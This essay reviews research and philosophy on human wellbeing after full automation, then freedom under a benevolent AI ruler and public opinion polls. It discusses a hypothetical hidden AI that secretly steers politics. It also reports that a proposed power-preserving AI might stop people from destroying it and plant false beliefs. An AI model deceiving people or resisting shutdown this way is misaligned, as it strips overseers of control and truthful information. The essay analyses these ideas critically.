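People could keep their income and rights after machines take over all useful work and still be miserable, because work gives many of them a reason to get up in the morning and the feeling that others rely on them. This hasn't yet happened to a whole society, but many people already live without jobs. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, covers research on several such groups. It finds that unemployed people tend to do badly and retired people tend to do well, so the lack of a job can't by itself explain how people fare.

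### What people lose with a job

Danish records give some of the clearest evidence that losing a job harms people. When a plant closes, healthy and sick workers alike lose their jobs, so poor health can't explain the dismissals. The economists Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen followed Danish men who had held steady jobs until their plants closed. As Chan and colleagues report, the men's risk of dying was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs, and still 11% higher 20 years later. If 3 in every 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, a 79% increase would raise that to about 5. Suicides and alcohol-related illness also rose. Denmark has a strong welfare system, so poverty is unlikely to explain all of this.

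Unemployment lowers people's satisfaction with their lives, and more so the longer it lasts. Yet some research finds that people with and without jobs are in about the same mood over an average day, because many people dislike being at work and the unemployed can spend those hours on things they enjoy. In a society without work, many people might likewise have pleasant days but think their lives are going badly.

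The social psychologist Marie Jahoda thought the harm came mainly from losing things other than money. In the early 1930s, she and two colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed, leaving most families on unemployment relief. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five benefits that they don't take it for:

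- a structure to the day
- contact with other people
- status and identity
- regular activity
- a share in a purpose larger than their own

Another psychologist, David Fryer, replied that Jahoda underrated money. People without an income can't plan ahead or do much with their free time, and he thought this loss of control caused most of the distress. Marienthal also fits his account, since its families were desperately poor.

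A generous basic income would prevent most of the harm if Fryer is right, but if Jahoda is right, people would still have empty days and no social standing. An Australian study that compared the two explanations partly supported both. Among unemployed people, money trouble was the strongest predictor of low wellbeing. A lack of status, daily structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but a lack of social contact or regular activity did not. The study surveyed people only once, though, so the link with daily structure may exist because unhappy people find it harder to organise their days.

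### People who could stop working

In several American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working. Many of the Swedish winners probably still needed a wage, since their average prize was a little under $400,000 in 2026 dollars, which would pay about $16,000 a year at a 4% return. Financial need is less likely to explain the American results, because in one study the average prize was $7.2 million, and the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average.

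Many of the Swedish winners did take a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. They seem to have wanted to work less, but not to stop. However, a lottery winner's friends are still at work during the week, and her employer still needs her. She might feel differently about working if a machine could do her whole job.

Retired people give more reason for hope. In large American surveys, over 90% of them say they are satisfied with their lives. One study tracked people through retirement and found that about 70% felt much the same afterwards, about 25% felt worse and then recovered, and about 5% became steadily happier. It found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently. But it included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring, so it may have missed those who fared worst.

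Retirement also has drawbacks. Comparisons between countries with different pension rules suggest that retiring early makes people's memory and thinking decline sooner. Their sense of purpose drops slightly on average, although it often rises among people who leave hard physical jobs in which they had little control over their work.

How well people live without work depends a lot on whether they chose to stop. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they had no real choice, usually because they fell ill, lost a job or had to look after a relative. They report worse physical and mental health than people who retired willingly, even after researchers account for income and earlier health. In a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job did worst, behind even those who worked for the money but would rather have been at home.

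The Gulf monarchies tried giving their citizens jobs as well as money. In 2001, the state employed more than 60% of working citizens in most Gulf countries, and 90% in the United Arab Emirates. In surveys across the Arab world, public employees say they are happier than private ones. Their jobs have traditionally been more secure, better paid and less demanding, and many young people in the Gulf would rather wait for one than take private work. A job evidently doesn't have to be demanding to suit people. But the surveys compare public employees with private ones, so they don't show whether the same citizens would have been just as happy with the salary and no job.

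During the Depression, the American Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men to plant trees and build parks. Those who took part lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. But the work was useful and prepared them for an economy that needed workers, so a government that paid people to plant trees more slowly than a robot could would not be offering them the same thing.

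### Would it help if nobody had a job?

Unemployed people suffer partly because they are breaking a rule that healthy adults should work. A German study found that unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached pension age and officially retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. In a wider European study, depression among people out of work fell by 23% once they passed the age for early retirement and were no longer expected to work.

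If machines did all the work, the expectation that people have a job might die out. A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, or many people in the same region, are also out of work. The worst period might therefore come halfway through automation, when millions have lost their jobs but most of their neighbours still have theirs.

Removing the stigma of unemployment may not be enough. In the Danish study, job loss raised death rates more where local unemployment was high, and the people of Marienthal grew listless even though nearly everyone they knew was also out of work. Both groups lived in economies where people needed jobs for money, and high unemployment made jobs harder to find. A secure income would remove the fear of going without money, but it might not have brought the villagers back to the library.

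### What the cash trials found

Several large experiments have paid people a regular income with no conditions, and compared them with similar people who received little or nothing.

| Country | Who received the money | Monthly payment | Planned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 | 3 years |
| Germany | 107 people living alone, aged 21 to 40 | €1,200 | 3 years |
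| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people, aged 25 to 58 | €560 | 2 years |
| Kenya | Every adult in the chosen villages | $22.50 | 12 years |

Sam Altman backed the American trial. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group who got $50 a month. They spent most of the time this freed on leisure. The money did not help them find better jobs, and it made no significant difference to how many earned degrees. At the end, 72% of recipients had jobs, compared with 74% of the comparison group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Recipients felt better about their lives in the first year, but no better than the comparison group in the second and third years.

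The German payments had a much more lasting effect. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to put a typical recipient ahead of about two thirds of the comparison group. Recipients also felt a stronger sense of purpose, slept longer and saw more of their friends. On average, 91% of the overall improvement remained in surveys 6 and 18 months after the payments ended, although WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), a press release from a university involved in the trial, puts the figure at around 80%.

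Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the Germans gained more because each of them lived alone at the start and controlled all the money, while the American payments went into households of about three people. Germany also has better public healthcare and welfare. The German recipients saved about a third of what they received, which may be one reason the improvement outlasted the payments. But with only 107 recipients, the size of the effect is uncertain.

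The Germans also kept their jobs. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of them working didn't change and that their working week fell by only about 1.3 hours. They therefore had both the money and all five of Jahoda's benefits. The trial shows what extra income can add to a working life, but not whether it can replace one.

Finland's basic income trial paid people who were already out of work. The €560 replaced their basic unemployment benefit, and they kept it if they found a job, so the trial mostly tested the effect of removing conditions from benefits. *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), from the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela, found that recipients were more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain. *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* reports that they worked about six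 days more in a year than other unemployed people, but a 2018 change in benefit rules makes that figure hard to interpret. A later study of official records, *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, found that recipients used fewer psychiatric drugs during the trial, but that this effect largely faded afterwards.

Only the Kenyan trial gives money to everyone in a community and promises it for more than a few years. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, surveyed the villages after nearly two years. People were less depressed and more satisfied with their lives, and households worked as much as before. Many people shifted hours from paid farm work to their own small businesses, especially shops. The combined profits of village businesses, before deducting the value of the family's own labour, rose by about half. These villagers were far from redundant,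 because they had plenty of useful things to do and had lacked the money to do them.

None of these trials comes close to a world where everybody stops working. In Kenya, 75 cents a day was too little to retire on. The German payments ended after three years, so a 30-year-old who gave up her career would have needed another one. All the recipients lived among people with jobs and could look for one themselves. Researchers could pay people more for longer, but they can't run a trial in which the rest of society has no use for human work.

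### When effort itself becomes pointless

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning if human effort had no practical use. According to a review of the book by the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and considers it the easier problem. Bostrom's solution is a culture that teaches people to enjoy conversation, nature, art, sport and food, just as schools now prepare them for employment.

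"Deep redundancy" would undermine these pastimes too. Tiny robots might one day condition people's bodies while they sleep, which would remove one reason to exercise. An AI might write Greek directly into their brains, so they would no longer have to study to learn it. Parents could also find that a machine comforts and teaches their child better than they do. People could still do all these things themselves, but they would be choosing a slower and worse way.

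Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten presents Bostrom's answers as a series of replies to people who are increasingly hard to satisfy. Someone who only wants to feel good could use technology to feel a deep and varied bliss, far better than any drug produces. Someone who thinks that's cheating could instead appreciate art, or scientific truths that machines have discovered. They might eventually exhaust Shakespeare, but Bostrom points out that some pleasures don't run out. A cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be as good as one they drank a century earlier.

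People who want a challenge could choose to do things the hard way. Climbers can already take a helicopter up a mountain, but few people think this makes climbing pointless. AI could also design tasks that stretch people's abilities, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". For those who want real danger, he briefly suggests places where machines would not rescue them. Alexander likes this idea but asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind about being rescued.

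People who want to make a difference to someone else are harder to satisfy. One person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb would matter. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and it is hard to imagine being proud of preventing that sadness. Bostrom's better answer is ritual. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur on someone's behalf, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfill her wish that they remember her.

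Alexander doubts that sport and religion would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift from his genes and training, there would be little reason to hold the competition. If everyone knew which religion was true, going to church might feel like filing a tax return. His point about sport applies mainly to spectators and champions. Tens of thousands of people run the London Marathon every year knowing they won't win, and many could predict their time to within a few minutes.

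The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose theory Bostrom discusses, thinks a meaningful life must be directed towards what is good in a way that produces some of it. People who aren't needed could not do that. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend this view against its rivals, so he shows only that one plausible theory allows for meaning in such a world. Nor does Bostrom explain how to weigh great pleasure against a loss of meaning, which readers would need to know to decide whether the exchange is worth it.

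The writer Calum Chace doubts that people will stop being needed, because every problem they have solved so far has revealed several new ones. That may well continue, but new problems would give people something useful to do only if machines weren't better at solving those too.

### A life of games

The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that most jobs are bad for people and likely to get worse. But he worries that automation will also leave people with fewer chances to achieve things, because an achievement has to come from a person's own effort and skill. A doctor who only reads out a machine's diagnosis, for example, cannot take credit for the cure. Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm call this loss the "achievement gap". Enhancement might close the gap by letting people keep up with machines, but Danaher fears that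 it would also preserve the competition that makes working life bad.

He would rather have people live for games. He borrows his definition from *The Grasshopper* (1978), in which the philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole by carrying it there, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Because players deliberately choose an inefficient method, a machine with a better method doesn't make their effort pointless. Many activities could become games under this definition, including carpentry and mathematics, and the players' skill and friendships would be real.

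The popularity of chess supports Danaher's view. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, yet by the end of 2022 the website Chess.com had 100 million members. But the Go champion Lee Sedol retired three years after losing to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an opponent that nobody could beat. People who play for pleasure may find it easier to live beside better machines than people who have devoted their lives to being the best.

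Critics object that games are trivial. Completing a very hard crossword is an achievement, but few people would rank it with curing a disease. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued in *Games and the Good* (2006) that achieving something difficult is valuable in itself, even if the goal is worthless. This explains why a crossword can be worth doing but leaves open whether a lifetime of them would be enough. Kirkus Reviews mentions Bostrom's remark that more people cheer a football goal than the end of a disease. People can care about games that much, but for now their lives also contain other things.

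Suits himself had doubts. His book ends with a vision in which the people of utopia decide that a life of nothing but games is hardly worth living. They start telling themselves that houses built by hand are better than houses built by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. A defender of games could answer that these people don't need to deceive themselves. Someone who builds a house by hand because she loves carpentry can admit that a machine would have built a better one. But this answer will not satisfy anyone who needs to believe that her work is useful.

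### Needed by whom?

The findings about money should apply under full automation. After plant closures during the recession that began in 2008, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who had stronger safety nets. Secure incomes would protect people from such harm whether or not jobs existed. The findings about stigma should apply too, once people stop expecting one another to work.

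The findings about choice are harder to interpret. Happy retirees chose when to leave, but under full automation nobody could choose to stay in a job that mattered. A government could let people keep their posts until they were ready to go, even after machines could do the work better. That would help people who already had careers, but not their grandchildren, who would never have a job.

The research on volunteering is the least likely to apply to people who aren't needed. Older people who volunteer for as little as an hour or two a week tend to be healthier and more satisfied, and Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that people can get the benefits of work from much less of it. But volunteers gain more when they feel others appreciate them. A retired teacher who helps at a food bank knows that fewer families would eat without her, and she would also know if robots could run it without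 her. Her neighbours think she has earned her rest after forty years of work. A 20-year-old who had never been useful to anyone would not have the comfort of knowing that others relied on them or of being seen to have earned a rest.

Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel show that a community can honour something other than paid work. Only a little over half of the men have jobs, and many of the others study religious texts full time, living on small stipends and their wives' wages. The community is poor, yet its members report being more satisfied with their lives than other Israeli Jews. Full-time study gives a man status, a timetable and a shared purpose, the three of Jahoda's benefits that mattered in the Australian study. But these men think they are needed. Many believe that their study protects the whole nation and that no machine could do it for them. Secular people would have to find something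 they believed in as firmly.

People can also need one another in ways that have nothing to do with skill. A girl who plays in a school concert wants her own father in the audience, even if a robot would listen more attentively. In European surveys, unemployed people see their friends and family about as much as workers do, so these relationships don't depend on having a job. They might still suffer if machines became very good company. A widower may always want to see his son, but the son may visit less often once he knows a patient and amusing machine is with his father every day.

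## Is it bad to be ruled well?

Suppose a kind and competent AI takes permanent charge of society. Nobody goes hungry, people find plenty to do, and the AI never mistreats anyone. Some philosophers would see nothing wrong with this. Others think people would still be unfree, however well the AI looked after them.

### The kindly master

On the welfare view, a government is good if people's lives go well by their own standards, no matter who is in charge. Elections matter because they discourage human rulers from neglecting or robbing people, so a society would not need them if its ruler would never do either.

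The republican view, which is unrelated to the American party, goes back to ancient Rome. A Roman slave might have a kind master who let him come and go as he pleased, but the master could withdraw that permission at any moment. Republicans call this domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, whether or not it ever does.

*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) uses Isaiah Berlin's comparison of choices to doors to set out three theories of freedom. For Thomas Hobbes, people are free if the door they want to use is open. Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then become free by learning to enjoy prison, so he required every door to be open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Philip Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper with the power to shut them, because people would get through only if the doorkeeper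 let them, even if he had never stopped anyone.

Domination comes in degrees, which in Pettit's account depend partly on how difficult or risky it would be for someone to interfere. An employer who can sack a worker on a whim dominates her more than one who has to convince a tribunal. A superintelligence could interfere with almost no difficulty or risk, so it would dominate people about as completely as anything could.

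Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even the friendliest AI would rule over us. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes, and he expects that people would try to please the AI much as dogs try to please their owners. Even if the AI were guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, it would still be able to, so Sparrow thinks people would stay free only if it were unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Even if someone did, the AI's idea of people's interests would be fixed, and people's own idea of them might come to differ from it.

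Morgan Luck replies in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God does not exist. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere with anyone, and nobody could overthrow him. Yet many people would like there to be such a God, including some who don't believe in one.

Luck thinks people should want the best amount of freedom, which may not be the most. He imagines that humans grow decadent and decide to wipe out every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxuries. An AI that could never act against human interests would not stop them, but an AI that dominated them could. Most people would presumably prefer the second AI.

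This is a good reason to think domination is sometimes worth accepting, but Luck agrees that people would lose some freedom. His argument also depends on the ruler interfering only for the right reasons. Believers think goodness is part of God's nature, whereas an AI would be good only if its developers had done their job well. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

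Another objection is that nobody meets the republican standard of freedom. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of citizens could always turn on any one of them, so if the mere ability to interfere makes people unfree, everyone is unfree already. Pettit answers that people could gather such broad support only for complaints against the government, not for an attack on an individual. That is too optimistic, because majorities have persecuted many minorities. A better answer is that domination is a matter of degree, and a single AI could dominate people more than their fellow citizens do because it wouldn't need millions of people to agree before it acted.

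### A ruler nobody knows about

The two views differ most over Tegmark's Protector God, the AI that looks after people while letting them feel in charge. In Conn's summary, it hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

Suppose a woman campaigns for ten years against a polluting factory and wins, because the AI has secretly arranged for the minister to give in. On the simplest welfare view, she has lost nothing, since the factory is gone and she is as proud as she would be of a real victory. A hidden ruler might even be better than an open one, because nobody has to live with the thought of being ruled.

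L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) defends a stricter version of the welfare view, in which people's satisfaction with their lives counts fully only if it is informed and their own. If learning the truth would make the campaigner feel cheated, her pride adds less to her welfare than she thinks. Hiding would also make some lives worse on any theory of welfare, because the AI would have to let some misfortunes happen. A world in which no child ever drowned would reveal the AI.

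On the republican view, the hidden ruler is worse than an open dictator. Pettit counts misleading people about their options as interfering with them, so this AI interferes with everyone who believes that voters decide what happens. People can petition, criticise, plan around or try to remove a ruler only if they know it exists.

Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow reads this as a test of whether people feel dominated, and assumes that they usually judge their situation correctly. Under a Protector God, people would wrongly feel free. The test as Pettit words it would still work, because people can have good reason for fear without knowing it.

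### If people took the place of pets

Philosophers' disagreement about real pets is also relevant here, since a loved dog already lives under a kind ruler it did not choose.

The law professor Gary Francione thinks that keeping pets is wrong even when their owners love them. The law treats animals as property, and breeders have made them permanently dependent on people. In *Pets* (2012), Francione urges readers to adopt existing animals because "they need our care", but he calls domestication itself morally wrong. According to The Ethics Centre's *The ethics of pets*, abolitionists like him would make all dependent animals disappear if they could wave a magic wand.

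A blog post, *Pets and Slavery* (2016), calls this position "deeply absurd". People may cut up their property for fun, but doing this to a dog would be cruelty, so a pet is not property in the ordinary sense. This weakens the complaint about ownership but not the one about dependence. Healey and Pepper, in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, therefore base their own case on people's power over pets. *Pets and power* (2025), an essay from the London School of Economics (LSE), points out that a pet relies on its guardian for everything it needs, and that the guardian has wide discretion over whether to provide it.

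People have a stronger claim than dogs against being kept as pets. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, argues that animals lack the interest in autonomy that makes slavery wrong in itself. If that is right, keeping dogs could be acceptable even though keeping humans is wrong.

A guardian might try to remove this difference by breeding people who don't mind. *Pets and Dependency*, also from the LSE, imagines chimpanzees that are as clever as wild ones but have been bred to be docile and unable to live without humans, who look after them well. Readers will probably disagree about whether this wrongs the chimpanzees. Doing the same to humans would be harder to defend, because people could understand the plan for their descendants and object to it.

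An AI that applied Francione's view to dependent humans would care for everyone alive and try to prevent further births. But many people want children, so the AI would have to override their wishes to spare their children a life under its control. Francione's argument makes more sense as a reason not to let people become dependent in the first place, since dogs can't go back to being wolves but humans haven't been domesticated yet.

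In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject Francione's conclusion. They argue that because people brought domesticated animals into human society, people owe them membership of it rather than a painless end. The animals would be fellow citizens, with a right to stay and a claim to have their interests counted in public decisions. They would also have a say through people who know them well enough to tell what they want, as some people with severe intellectual disabilities already do through their carers. Wild animals would instead have something like sovereign nations, which humans should mostly leave alone.

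Humans in the animals' place would do much better under *Zoopolis* than under Francione's view. They would belong to the society that the AI ran, and they could speak for themselves, but having a say would not necessarily give them control. A dog's preferences might affect which park it visits without affecting whether the city builds a road through the park.

Even equal votes might give humans little influence. Forethought raises the possibility that digital minds will deserve political rights and vastly outnumber people, in which case democratic principles might favour handing power to them. If a trillion AIs had one vote each, 8.3 billion humans would have less than 1% of the vote. People might prefer a territory of their own where AIs had no votes, similar to the territories *Zoopolis* proposes for wild animals. Republicans would still ask whether the AIs could take that territory back.

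### Consent and democracy

In November 2026, Teslo objected that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or how most of humanity would have consented to one. A worldwide referendum might secure the consent of the people who voted, but it would also bind everyone born later. John Stuart Mill thought that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all future use of it. Voters who chose a permanent ruler would be giving up their grandchildren's freedom as well as their own. Later elections could settle only the matters that the ruler left to voters.

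Defenders of handover can answer that people already depend on institutions they can't steer. A baker in Lisbon can't control the price of flour or the interest rate on her loan. Her vote has almost no chance of deciding an election, and she didn't choose to be born under Portuguese law. The political scientist David Runciman takes this comparison further in *The Handover* (2023). According to the Hay Festival's description, he sees states and corporations as "immensely powerful robots" that people began building hundreds of years ago and that now rule the world.

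A commenter on Forethought's newsletter adds that most people have no real political power today but still run their own lives, and might do so even more freely under a benevolent emperor. This is plausible, because a state that never jailed people unjustly or lost their paperwork would leave them with more time and more options than most governments do.

For a republican, however, the baker can lack control without being dominated. The price of flour results from millions of separate decisions, and no one person can raise it to punish her. Her government could dominate her, but Pettit thinks it need not if citizens share control of it through elections, courts, a free press and protest. When a law goes against her, she should have reason to think she was unlucky, not that someone in power was hostile or indifferent to her. Under a permanent AI ruler, she could appeal a decision only to the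 ruler that made it.

Many governments fail this test. Someone living under a cruel dictator has no share of control to lose, so a kind AI would make her life much better without making her any less free. Teslo's objection is therefore strongest in countries where democracy works fairly well.

### What dependent spouses gain and lose

People who rely on a spouse's income have a mild form of this problem. Like retirees, they tend to do well if they chose the arrangement, which fits the welfare view. But Chan and colleagues also found that dependence can make it harder for them to leave an unhappy relationship, and they are in trouble if the money stops.

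Changes in divorce law suggest that the freedom to leave affects how people treat one another. From the late 1960s, many American states began letting either spouse end a marriage without the other's agreement. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers estimated in 2006 that domestic violence fell by roughly 30% in those states, and that suicide among women fell by 8–16%. Some victims left, and some violent spouses may have behaved better because their partners could now leave.

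A welfare theorist who isn't certain that a guardian will stay kind therefore has good reason to want the same protections that a republican wants. The two disagree only about a guardian who is certain to stay kind, and nobody has yet found a way to establish that a guardian will.

### What would make dependence less objectionable

A right to leave would help only if people had somewhere to go. In 1748, David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to his government by staying in the country. He compared it to claiming that a man who wakes up on a ship at sea accepts the captain's authority because he is free to jump overboard. A spouse who walks out can look for a job, but people whose work is worth nothing would need land, machines and energy that the guardian didn't control for a right to leave to be much use to them.

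People could also keep a right to revoke the guardian's power. In emergencies, the Roman republic gave a dictator almost unlimited authority for no more than six months. The limit held for about three centuries. Sulla and Julius Caesar later ignored it because they had armies and nobody could make them step down. An AI's authority could lapse every ten years unless voters renewed it, but this would work only if the AI couldn't ignore the result. Sparrow notes that the final check on any government is the people's ability to overthrow it, and a superintelligence could probably outwit anyone who tried. So this protection is much more realistic for an AI that runs a hospital system or a tax office than for one that runs everything.

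Having several guardians would address part of that problem. Pettit says republicans have disagreed about how to divide power but have all rejected rule by a single person or body. If one AI treated its people badly, they could move to another, and the others might step in on their behalf. This arrangement would work poorly if all the guardians were copies of one model, since they would share its faults. Guardians that differed might collude against people, or harm them while fighting one another. They would also have no economic reason to compete for residents they didn't need, so people would still depend heavily on the guardians wanting to help.

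Developers could also design AI to preserve people's power. Jobst Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring a person's power by the range of goals they could attain. For each goal, the AI estimates the chance that the person would succeed if they pursued it, and counts a success for less if it would take longer. Leaving out that adjustment, and using the values the paper recommends, the formula is:

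power in bits = log₂ (sum of the squared chances of attaining each goal)

Suppose Maria might want to spend next year on the coast, in the mountains, in the city or on her sister's farm. If she were sure to reach whichever she chose, each chance would be 1, the squares would add up to 4, and she would have 2 bits of power. The table shows how her power changes with the number of places and her chance of reaching each one.

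| What Maria can attain | Sum of squared chances | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four places, for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| Any of two places, for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
| Any of eight places, with a 50% chance | 2 | 1 bit |
| Any of four places, with a 50% chance | 1 | 0 bits |
| One place, for certain | 1 | 0 bits |

Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable options, so two certain options count as much as eight that each have a 50% chance. The AI doesn't need to know where Maria wants to go. If she could live in only one place and learned to love it, her power would still be zero, just as Isaiah Berlin's contented prisoner would still be unfree.

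When the AI adds up the power of many people, it gives the most weight to those who have the least, and developers can choose how strongly it favors them. At a setting of 3, if everyone had one bit of power, no gain for seven people could make up for taking away an eighth person's only bit.

Heitzig and Potham worked out how such an AI would behave in simple mathematical examples. It would ask people to confirm orders they might have given by mistake, and it would make binding promises so they could plan around it. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would lose its help for good. Heitzig and Potham also think it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. An AI that maximised human power could therefore deny people the right to take away its own power, and mislead them much as a Protector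 God would.

Republicans would find a deeper problem with this measure. The AI calculates Maria's chances on the assumption that it will keep behaving as it plans to, so she still gets 2 bits if it controls every road but intends to let her through. The measure reflects whether all her options are open, which was Berlin's concern, but largely leaves out whether someone else has the power to close them, which is Pettit's.

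Heitzig and Potham suggest that developers could make the AI assume there is a small risk that it will start acting at random, or even try to reduce people's power. Suppose Maria needs its help to reach any of the four places, and there is a 10% chance that the help will stop. Her chance of reaching each place falls to 90%, and her power falls from 2 bits to about 1.7. She would keep her 2 bits if she could reach the places by herself, so the AI would have a reason to teach her to drive. She would then depend on it less, though it would still dominate her if it could close the roads.

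## What people say they want

Philosophers disagree about whether people would be worse off under a kind AI. Pollsters have often asked the public about jobs and brain implants, but much less often about being replaced or looked after by AI.

### Tegmark's readers

When *Life 3.0* came out in 2017, Tegmark invited readers to choose among his twelve scenarios. He also asked whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious. He published charts of the answers from the first 14,866 people and promised to update them as more came in.

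These readers' answers can't be taken to represent the public's, because the people who took part had come across the book or its website and cared enough to fill in a form. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error below one percentage point, but adding more volunteers doesn't make them more representative of the public. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postcards from readers and other Americans and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election, in which he won all but two states.

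The scenario descriptions also include how the people in them feel. In Conn's guide, which the survey page recommends, most people under the Benevolent Dictator approve of its rule, while the humans in Zookeeper lament their fate. People who prefer the first scenario may therefore be choosing happiness over misery, regardless of who is in charge.

### Superintelligence and machine rule

Polls of Americans find little enthusiasm for building superintelligence soon. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven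 safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

Much of this opposition may be conditional. When the same people considered "expert-level" AI, 40% wanted to halt development until it was safe and 17% wanted to rule it out for good. In an earlier poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 63% wanted a law to prevent superintelligent AI from ever being achieved (Evanson, *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*). That is almost the same as the Future of Life Institute's 64%, but for a much stronger demand. People who would accept a safe superintelligence might still support a ban if a poll doesn't offer the option of waiting.

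Both sponsors want stricter rules, and they chose the poll questions, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong. The Future of Life Institute put polling in the headline when it announced a call for prohibition (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

Respondents' reasons fit the four outcomes quite well. They rated extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power as the best reasons not to develop advanced AI, and solving major problems and creating abundance as the best reasons to develop it. They seem to want what people on a basic income would have, without the dependence of people kept as pets.

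People in other countries may be more willing to trust a machine's judgement. In early 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input on AI, worked with the Windfall Trust to survey 1,041 people in 64 countries. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 38% agreed that AI would make better decisions than elected governments about how AI affects their lives, while 28% disagreed. Agreeing with this is far from wanting to hand power to AI, because a government can take an AI's advice and keep the power to reject it. The result may also reflect a low opinion of governments, since 56% of respondents distrusted their own.

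### Jobs or income

Many people say they would rather work than be paid not to. For *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* (Ramamurti, December 2025), Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Chan and colleagues report that 67% said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Even among younger people and non-voters, the groups keenest on being free to pursue their own interests, fewer than 30% thought this freedom would make such a world good.

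Asked who should own the robots and AI systems, the same Americans most often chose equal shares for every citizen. Even Trump voters preferred broad sharing to private ownership. As a response to job losses, respondents preferred a government jobs guarantee to a basic income, although consistent Democratic voters leaned towards a basic income.

The Collective Intelligence Project found a similar preference abroad. It asked people to choose between two societies in which AI handles most tasks. One guarantees everyone a job with shorter hours and better conditions, and the other guarantees an income and no longer centres on work. People preferred the society with guaranteed jobs by 52% to 39%. The gap was smallest in North America, at 47% to 41%, while people in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America clearly preferred jobs. People who were short of money also preferred jobs, except for those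 who disliked their current job, who split about evenly.

Two thirds of respondents said their job made a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 27% said it met their own standard of a good job, so they were not simply defending the jobs they had. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, TIME, 2026) also reports that 40% expected AI to automate their job within ten years, while only 21% thought it should.

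People may find the choice easier in a survey than they would under full automation. This one did not ask whether people would still want a guaranteed job if a machine could do the work better and more cheaply.

People can also support a basic income while preferring a job. The table compares four shortened questions. Three come from American polls: one by the Pew Research Center that Fortune (2017) reported, one by Gallup from about the same time, and one by the progressive pollster Data for Progress. The last row is the choice between two societies.

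| Where and when | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2017 | Should the government guarantee an income that covers basic needs? | 61% yes, 39% no |
| United States, about 2018 | Should workers who lose their jobs to AI get a basic income? | 48% yes, 52% no |
| United States, July 2026 | Should a tax on AI companies fund a basic income? | 59% yes |
| 64 countries, early 2026 | Would you prefer guaranteed income or guaranteed jobs? | 39% income, 52% jobs |

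Each pollster asked something different, so these figures do not show whether support is rising or falling over time. Gallup asked about paying only displaced workers, so its version was not universal. Among its supporters, 46%, or about 22% of all Americans, would pay higher personal taxes for it. A tax on AI companies is more appealing because most voters don't expect to pay it. But Data for Progress found that the same tax was more popular, at 74%, when it paid for creating jobs.

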